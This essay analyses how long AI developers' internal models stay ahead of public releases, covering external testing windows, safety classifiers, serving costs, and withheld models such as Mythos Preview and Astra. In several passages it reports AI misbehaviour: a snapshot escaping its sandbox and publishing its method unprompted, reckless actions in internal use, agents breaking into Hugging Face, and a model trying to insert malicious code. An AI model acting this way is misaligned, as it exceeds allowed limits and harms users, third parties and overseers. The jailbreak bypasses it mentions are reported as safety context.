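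Between 2024 and early 2026, half the time between an average company's flagship models also fell from 3.5 months to 0.9. That alone would have cut the average lag by more than two and a half months, so some of the apparent speedup in release comes from companies producing models faster.

The clearest evidence of a small gap comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic listed the kinds of model it served to customers and staff, and wrote that no internal model then had capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. The list covered models in use, so the statement could be true even if a stronger model was in training. Staff received Mythos Preview on 24 February.

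### Did they lengthen again in 2026?

Developers have held back general release of their strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners, and OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a limited release that it expected to last weeks, not months. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan in August to release Model 2 at all. Ordinary updates show no similar sign of delay. Opus 4.7 went on general sale nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

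Unreleased models like Model 2 also distort any average. They have no release delay, so the average leaves them out, even though their users are ahead of the public for as long as those models remain the best. A company could keep its strongest model internal, release its weaker ones within two weeks, and still have an average delay of less than two weeks. Including Mythos Preview through its successor, Fable 5, partly corrects for this, but Model 2 has no known successor of this kind.

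Anthropic tried to limit the delay for Fable 5 by releasing it sooner in a more restricted form. It explained in its launch post that it had set the safeguards cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Safety problems can also delay a model before it is finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models the company had not yet released. Such a pause lengthens the wait before release if we count from the end of pre-training, but not if we count from the final snapshot. It also delays the version that staff use, so it may not widen the gap between internal and public models.

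Buck and Anders had expected that delays might grow again if AI sped up one company's research so much that it pulled clearly ahead. They argued that the company would then feel less pressure to sell its best models and could keep them for its own work. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it was worried about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, so neither case fits that description. Anthropic's Model 2, which its staff rely on for everyday work, fits better, although the company calls it exploratory.

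## What work fills the time between training and release?

After pre-training, a developer still has to turn the model into a usable assistant, test it for dangerous abilities, build safeguards, fit it into products and find enough chips to run it for customers. Many of these steps overlap. Outside testers usually get a model for one to three weeks, which is too short to explain a delay of several months. The reason developers or reporters have given for a long delay is often that the model or its safeguards were not yet good enough.

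### How Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8 is a good example of routine release work because it was an ordinary upgrade and weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Anthropic described this work in the system card it published on 28 May 2026, six weeks after releasing Opus 4.7.

After pre-training, the model went through what Anthropic called "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The company also hires workers through outside platforms to choose between a model's answers and try to make it misbehave. It generally tests several snapshots of a model for dangerous abilities, so this testing overlaps with training. Staff also piloted Opus 4.8 under automated monitoring for bad behaviour.

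Other tests had to wait until training was over, because most results in the system card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on. Anthropic also ran a one-week bug bounty for prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or file that trick a model into doing something its user did not ask for. The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran their own assessments.

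In Anthropic's usual sign-off process, specialists write up the evidence on each catastrophic risk and colleagues comment on it. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides whether the model changes the company's latest risk assessment.

Anthropic gave no dates in this outline, so outsiders cannot tell how long the process took. The six weeks since Opus 4.7's release don't establish this either, because work on the new model may have started before Opus 4.7 came out. Anthropic clearly prepares several releases at once, since it released Opus 5 in July 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, six days later.

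An upgrade like Opus 4.8 also needs less testing than the company's best model so far. Anthropic's policy requires a new public risk analysis only for a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The biological results Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 came from automated tests. For Mythos Preview, it also used expert testers and ran two uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. More chips make automated tests faster but do little to speed up a trial with human participants.

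### Further training

Post-training has no natural end. A developer stops when the model seems good enough, and that depends partly on what rivals sell.

Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and planned to launch it in June. It missed that date because it was trying to fix the model's weak coding, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) reports that coding was still a problem after Google updated the training data, and that some employees worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling ahead. The model was still unreleased on 3 September, when Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) contrasted the delay with the record pace of Google's smaller models.

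Competition probably made this delay longer. Google could have launched a weaker model in June, but customers would have compared it with better coding models from its rivals. Google's staff were waiting for the improved version too, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean they were far ahead of the public.

### How long do outside evaluators get?

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities often want a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator a version without the usual safety training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also receives versions with reduced safeguards. It had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed agreements with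 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), is the best collection of testing times. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected the results. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Launch | Outside evaluator | Time reported |
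|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
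| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Chen could include only models with a published testing duration, exact or approximate. Many others had outside tests of unknown length, so the typical testing period may be longer or shorter than these figures. Some evaluators also tested a checkpoint that may have differed from the released model.

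Testers can also have less time for testing than their access dates suggest. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch, but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

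Evaluation results can also arrive too late to change much. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to fix it within six days or postpone the launch.

METR's tests of Anthropic's models in autumn 2026 were a little longer than most of those in the table. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, as well as scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers from the company and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days with Opus 5.5, in which it ran five tasks. Each period was half the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as appropriate for most serious risks.

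More time would not solve every problem with evaluating models. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it did not have enough hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators often get too little access and information as well as too little time.

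Outside tests can overlap with other release work. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its conclusions on 23 September, but the summary came out with the model's system card on 9 November, 47 days later. Something other than METR's test must have filled most of those weeks. The September date also shows that Anthropic was already testing a stronger model when it launched Opus 5.5. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, while Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as roughly equal to Fable 5.1 on most work.

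### Building and tuning classifiers

To build a classifier that blocks misuse, a developer collects examples of harmful and harmless requests, trains a program to tell them apart and chooses how cautious it should be. Testers then look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that it gets past the classifier. A more cautious setting stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, such as a programmer's attempt to fix a security flaw.

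Much of the work on a classifier can happen while the main model is still in training, because the classifier is a separate program. A developer can also reuse earlier work. Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity safeguards like those on Anthropic's strongest models. But a developer cannot be sure how strict the classifier must be until it knows what the new model can do.

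Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with cautious settings, as it had Fable 5, and accepted a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 until its classifiers improved, and that some launches slipped.

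### Products, cloud partners and lawyers

Before launch, a developer connects the new model to its apps and programming interface, sets a price, and lets some customers try it. One early tester of Opus 5.5 moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Trials like this can run alongside safety tests. Developers rarely say how long the trials take, but an upgrade that works with existing products should need less preparation than a new kind of product.

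Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models, but work with them need not hold up a general release, because a developer can release a model to its own customers first. When Opus 5.5 launched, it was already available in Claude, and Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were due to offer it, according to Impress Watch's *Claude Opus 5.5登場 Fable 5.1並みの性能をOpus 5より40%安価に* (2026).

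Lawyers check matters such as contracts, privacy and compliance, mostly out of public view. One public example is the review of METR's evaluation summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the public summary because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation. The summary still came out on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced the models. It is not known how long the review took.

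### What does it cost to serve a model?

To answer requests quickly, a developer keeps a model's weights in the memory of its AI chips, so larger models need more chips for each running copy. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the example below uses two invented models, with 2 trillion and 200 billion parameters, and assumes one byte per parameter.

An Nvidia B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory. The large model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and would fit on 12 chips, but the system also needs memory for users' conversations, so suppose it uses 16. The small model's weights take up 200 gigabytes and need two chips, which leaves plenty of room for conversations. In spring 2026, renting a chip of this generation cost $4.08 an hour, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Suppose each copy produces 10 million tokens an hour across all its users.

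| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 trillion | 200 billion |
| Memory for weights | 2,000 GB | 200 GB |
| Chips per copy | 16 | 2 |
| Rent per hour | $65.28 | $8.16 |
| Cost per million tokens | $6.53 | $0.82 |

The large model costs eight times as much to run. Real costs depend heavily on how many requests each copy can handle at once. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory.

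Published prices differ in the same direction. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 60% less than Fable 5.1, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, which implies prices of $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). These prices also include profit and other expenses, so they do not show how large the models are.

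The number of tokens a model needs matters too. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, but Anthropic expects typical work to cost about 40% less. That implies Opus 5.5 uses about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work, so Anthropic can probably serve more customers with the same chips.

### Can a chip shortage delay a finished model?

Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips free for the large model, enough to run 1,000 copies. If customers would keep 1,500 copies busy, the developer is 8,000 chips short. It could wait for more chips, take some from research or other products, raise the price, or limit each customer's use. Its own staff might need only 20 copies, or 320 chips. A shortage can therefore keep a model from the public without keeping it from employees, which widens the gap.

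Developers were short of computing power in 2026. Tunguz reports that the rental price of $4.08 was 48% higher than two months earlier. He also quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, saying the company was not pursuing some things "because we don't have enough compute". OpenAI also scaled back its video tool Sora to free computing power for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

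It is harder to show that a shortage delayed a particular model. Tunguz gives capacity and security as reasons for restricting access to the most advanced models, citing Anthropic's decision to limit its newest model to about forty organisations. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger of cyberattacks. A lack of chips may have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Poor coding was the reported cause of Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay, although Google's quick release of small Flash models in the meantime might suggest that chips were scarce.

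### Which steps shrink under competition?

Outside testing is among the easiest steps to cut because developers give evaluators early access voluntarily (Apollo Research, 2026) and can launch before an evaluator has finished. Testing appears to have become much shorter after the first GPT-4 models, based on Chen's figures. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, and testers had GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before launch. By 2025, most reported testing periods were three weeks or less. But the earlier figures cover long, informal programmes with many experts, while most later ones cover a single organisation's tests.

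Even short delays can hurt a developer's competitive position. When Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers can save time without testing less by starting tests earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators whose access is similar to an employee's. These evaluators could study a model during training, before they face pressure from a release date.

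Other steps are harder to shorten. A developer cannot test the final snapshot before it exists, and it must wait for suppliers to deliver any new chips it needs. The tests can still be quick if the developer has prepared them on earlier versions.

It is unclear whether safety testing or product work takes longer, because developers publish few dates for either and post-training serves both purposes. For example, OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 made it both safer and more useful. Safety testing for an ordinary upgrade could fit into a few weeks. A ten-business-day outside test and a one-week bug bounty would take three weeks in sequence, or two if they overlapped. Both totals are within the informal estimate of two to six weeks for an update. If every outside test lasted the EU code's 20 business days, outside testing would take four weeks and could become the longest part of a fast release.

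## Which models were withheld or delayed for fear of misuse?

OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared people might misuse it. The next major case came seven years later, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model a few months later, and the US government delayed models from both companies. The delays ranged from about two weeks to nine months.

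### GPT-2 and the fear of misinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a weaker version, because it worried that larger versions would let people mass-produce plausible text and spread misinformation. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, about nine months later.

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls Mythos Preview the first major language model since GPT-2 to be delayed over possible harm to society, and describes the fear about GPT-2 as overblown in hindsight. GPT-2 shows that a developer can misjudge a danger, but it is a weak guide to the later cases, because OpenAI was guessing in 2019 what people would do with fluent text, while Anthropic had test results in 2026 in which its model had exploited flaws in real software.

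### How Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The model's own actions were also a concern, alongside misuse by customers. In one test, researchers put an early snapshot in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and asked it to break out and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher. The model got out, emailed Bowman, and posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use in which the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task. Understanding AI reports that the most severe incidents involved earlier versions.

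In March, the magazine Fortune obtained an early draft of Anthropic's launch post, so outsiders learned of the model at most five weeks after staff started using it. The draft described "a large, compute-intensive model" that would be very expensive to run. Understanding AI could not confirm that its copy was the leaked text, though Fortune had described the model in similar terms. Readers of the leak knew that a stronger model existed but could not check how good it was.

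Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it was restricting the model mainly because of its hacking ability. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Its public predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

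These two numbers are hard to compare, because Graham was describing what Mythos Preview could find, while the figure for Opus 4.6 counts what it had found. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. Because 99% of the flaws it found were still unfixed, Anthropic could not safely publish most of the details, and outsiders could not verify much of the total.

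Anthropic also tested both models on writing a working exploit for one component of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded in less than 1% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%. The test doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview was at taking over computers, because it covered only one of the browser's layers of defence. Most of the successes also used two flaws that Firefox's developers have since fixed, and without those flaws Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress.

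Mythos Preview was dangerous partly because it was cheap to use. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search that took 1,000 runs and cost $20,000 in total. Understanding AI argues that skilled and well-funded attackers could already break into most systems, but that the labour often cost too much to be worthwhile. A model that does the same work cheaply makes many more targets worth attacking.

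More than 40 organisations got access in April so they could check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them joined Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, according to Axios: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. It later extended access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

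It is hard to say how much of the wait was due to fear of misuse, because the model never had a planned release date. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had not formally planned to make this version generally available. A still smaller group had tried the model before April, and Graham called its feedback "overwhelmingly clear". Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require the decision.

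Anthropic spent part of the spring building safeguards strong enough for a public version. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

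On 9 June, Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to selected users. Anthropic told existing partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. At first, Fable 5's safeguards diverted most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so biologists gained much less from the launch than typical programmers did.

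Customers lost both versions three days later, when the US government intervened. The table shows how long each stage lasted.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who had access outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 7 April | 42 days | A few early testers, for at least part of the period |
| 7 April to 9 June | 63 days | Selected partners (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 to 12 June | 3 days | Everyone (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
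| 12 to 26 June | 14 days | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June to 1 July | 5 days | Some US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| From 1 July | – | Everyone (Fable 5) and some organisations (Mythos 5) |

In the 127 days from 24 February to 1 July, the general public could use a model of this class for about three.

### How the US government delayed releases

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory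 licensing.

An earlier draft, from May, would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30 days come before the limited release, so if a developer used all of them and then gave partners 63 days, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the public would wait 93 days. The added delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer was still working on safeguards.

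On the evening of 12 June, before the framework was in place, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls in this way.

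The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

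Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, and the government had not given the company a detailed written explanation. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. The government did not ban the other models that Anthropic says could do the same work.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline, during which Opus 4.8 was again the best Anthropic model the public could use. The order did not cover Anthropic's American staff, so it probably widened the gap between the models some employees could use and those available to the public.

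Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also restricted at first. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a limited preview. Altman thought agreeing to this was the best way to reach a wide release quickly. The preview began on 26 June, and Quartz (2026) reported the wider launch on 9 July, 13 days later.

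The delay was short, but it shows how much influence the government had over a release that no law required it to approve. Quartz points out that the restrictions went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also objected, warning that limits on access could undermine US strategy in the race with China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

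### Why OpenAI slowed down Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure.

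Astra's own test results caused a further slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

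OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, many tasks and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. It also now required automated monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

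By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In expert-led tests, it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

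OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding computer systems when a task was too hard. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The lower rate is encouraging, but these were OpenAI's own tests and don't show how Astra behaves in every real setting.

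OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. It planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to the launch announcement quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). Only a small group of testers got the model's advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to let more security professionals use them later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

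Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, but the safety work may have delayed it by more or less than that. OpenAI gave no original release date and was still evaluating Astra on 7 August, so it might not have been ready to launch. On the other hand, the training pause after the Hugging Face attack had probably already delayed the model.

Anthropic's staff could keep using Mythos Preview while the public waited. OpenAI's pause also restricted its own staff, so it probably did less to widen the gap between internal and public use. The release then closed most of that gap for ordinary work, but most customers still could not use the model's full hacking ability.

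### Were the warnings just marketing?

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. *Behold Mythos!* reported that some observers suspected Anthropic of using safety concerns to persuade customers that it had the strongest technology, though the article itself considered the split into public and restricted versions reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to impress investors.

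OpenAI mixed warnings with promotion. Two days after it rated Astra's hacking ability critical, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested to reporters that the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Outside tests support the warnings about hacking, however. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete simulated attacks that earlier models could not, and Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead in cybersecurity. The institute later recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most by Mythos 5. In one, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

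The evidence for a huge lead in general ability is much weaker. Fable 5 ranked first on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but only four points above Opus 4.8. Anthropic could therefore have had good reason to restrict the model's hacking skills while also benefiting from exaggerated beliefs about its other abilities.

The delays also cost the companies money. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, and OpenAI wrote that its security changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios noted that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings. A company could accept these costs for publicity, but the publicity would be expensive.

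Commercial pressure was clearer in how Anthropic later adjusted its safeguards. After customers complained about refusals, the company launched updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 1 September. It said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions related to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The company had probably both learned to block more precisely and become willing to accept a little more risk to keep customers.

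### Was Anthropic short of chips?

There is better evidence for a chip shortage. Anthropic charged Mythos Preview's partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Its annualised revenue had grown from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had cut customers' usage limits at busy times. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power for a wide release.

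A shortage of capacity cannot fully explain why Anthropic offered Mythos Preview in April only to selected organisations, and only for cybersecurity. The company could have sold it more widely at a high price and with strict limits, much as it did with Fable 5 in June, when capacity was also short. Developers could use Fable 5 immediately, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost for two weeks, after which they would have to pay for what they used until Anthropic had more capacity.

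A shortage would have made caution cheaper, though, because Anthropic would have lost less revenue by turning customers away if it could serve only a few anyway. The lower price in June also suggests that the new model was cheaper to run, so part of the 63-day wait may have been for a model that Anthropic could afford to offer widely.

Understanding AI also suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to protect its lead. Competitors learn from every release, and they copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1 within months. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft, which both build rival models. They had agreed to use it only for security work, but they could still see how capable it was, so secrecy was probably not Anthropic's main aim.

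### Did rivals take six to eighteen months to catch up?

Graham predicted in April that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Axios reported the forecast and cited an unnamed source who claimed that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies.

The forecast was probably too slow. OpenAI released Astra 149 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, about a month before Graham's earliest date. OpenAI described Astra much as Anthropic had described Mythos Preview, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software with little or no human help. The companies used different tests, so the two models may not have been equally good, but Astra seems to have been at least roughly comparable.

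Some rivals may have caught up even earlier. In late June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best US models in cybersecurity. If the comparison included Mythos-class models without their safeguards, the Chinese systems would have caught up less than three months after the forecast. However, few outsiders could test those models, and on 30 June Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

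The answer also depends on what counts as a release. In September, OpenAI gave only selected testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. If Graham meant models that anyone could use for hacking, Astra's launch did not prove the forecast wrong.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking ability also looks different when measured by internal access instead of release dates. OpenAI's staff had Astra no later than 7 August, 164 days after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview. If that early version of Mythos Preview was already as capable as Astra, Anthropic was up to about five and a half months ahead internally. If only the April version was as capable, the lead was at most four months.

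## What do unreleased models in mathematics and programming contests show?

Unlike most of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, a mathematical proof is safe to publish, so outsiders can check it. The proof's publication date also shows that the model had the ability by then, though it may have had the ability much earlier if nobody had tried it on that problem.

Contests provide similar evidence. The problems are new, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, and the organisers set the time limit and the scoring.

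But a correct proof doesn't show how much of the achievement came from the model and how much from extra computing power, expert guidance or the company's choice of which results to announce.

### The contests of 2025

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this performance as matching the world's best high-school students. Both models worked within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI used an experimental model without internet access or other tools, and three former medallists graded its answers. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel,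 and the contest's coordinators graded its answers.

OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google gave its gold-level model to a small group of mathematicians. On 1 August, it released a faster version of Deep Think to paying subscribers, but that version reached only bronze level on the same problems.

When the evaluation project MathArena tested public models on the 2025 problems, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 13 points. Within days, however, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got the same model to solve five of the six problems by making it repeatedly check and correct its work. They initially gave it short hints on two problems. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, that also solved five.

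The lag was therefore a few days if Huang and Yang's procedure counts as a public match, and 131 days if only DeepSeek's model does. Neither figure is ideal, because Huang and Yang added a method that ordinary users did not have, and by November the problems and their solutions had been online for four months.

OpenAI's result at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students, depended much less on an unreleased model. Its system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, while the best human team solved 11 and Google's Deep Think solved 10. GPT-5, released that August, produced correct solutions to 11. An experimental model solved the last and hardest problem and chose which solutions to submit. GPT-5 might therefore have scored lower alone, but it was clearly close to the full system's performance.

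### Which 2026 results came from unreleased models?

By 2026, companies had moved on from contests to unsolved problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a new internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a special system around it to search for proofs. The public could not use the model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

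By 1 August, OpenAI had solved ten more problems with "an internal version of Astra". Mathematicians had made no progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices, a model that was already publicly available.

Anthropic had a more mixed result that month. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that proven minimum to 67.2%.

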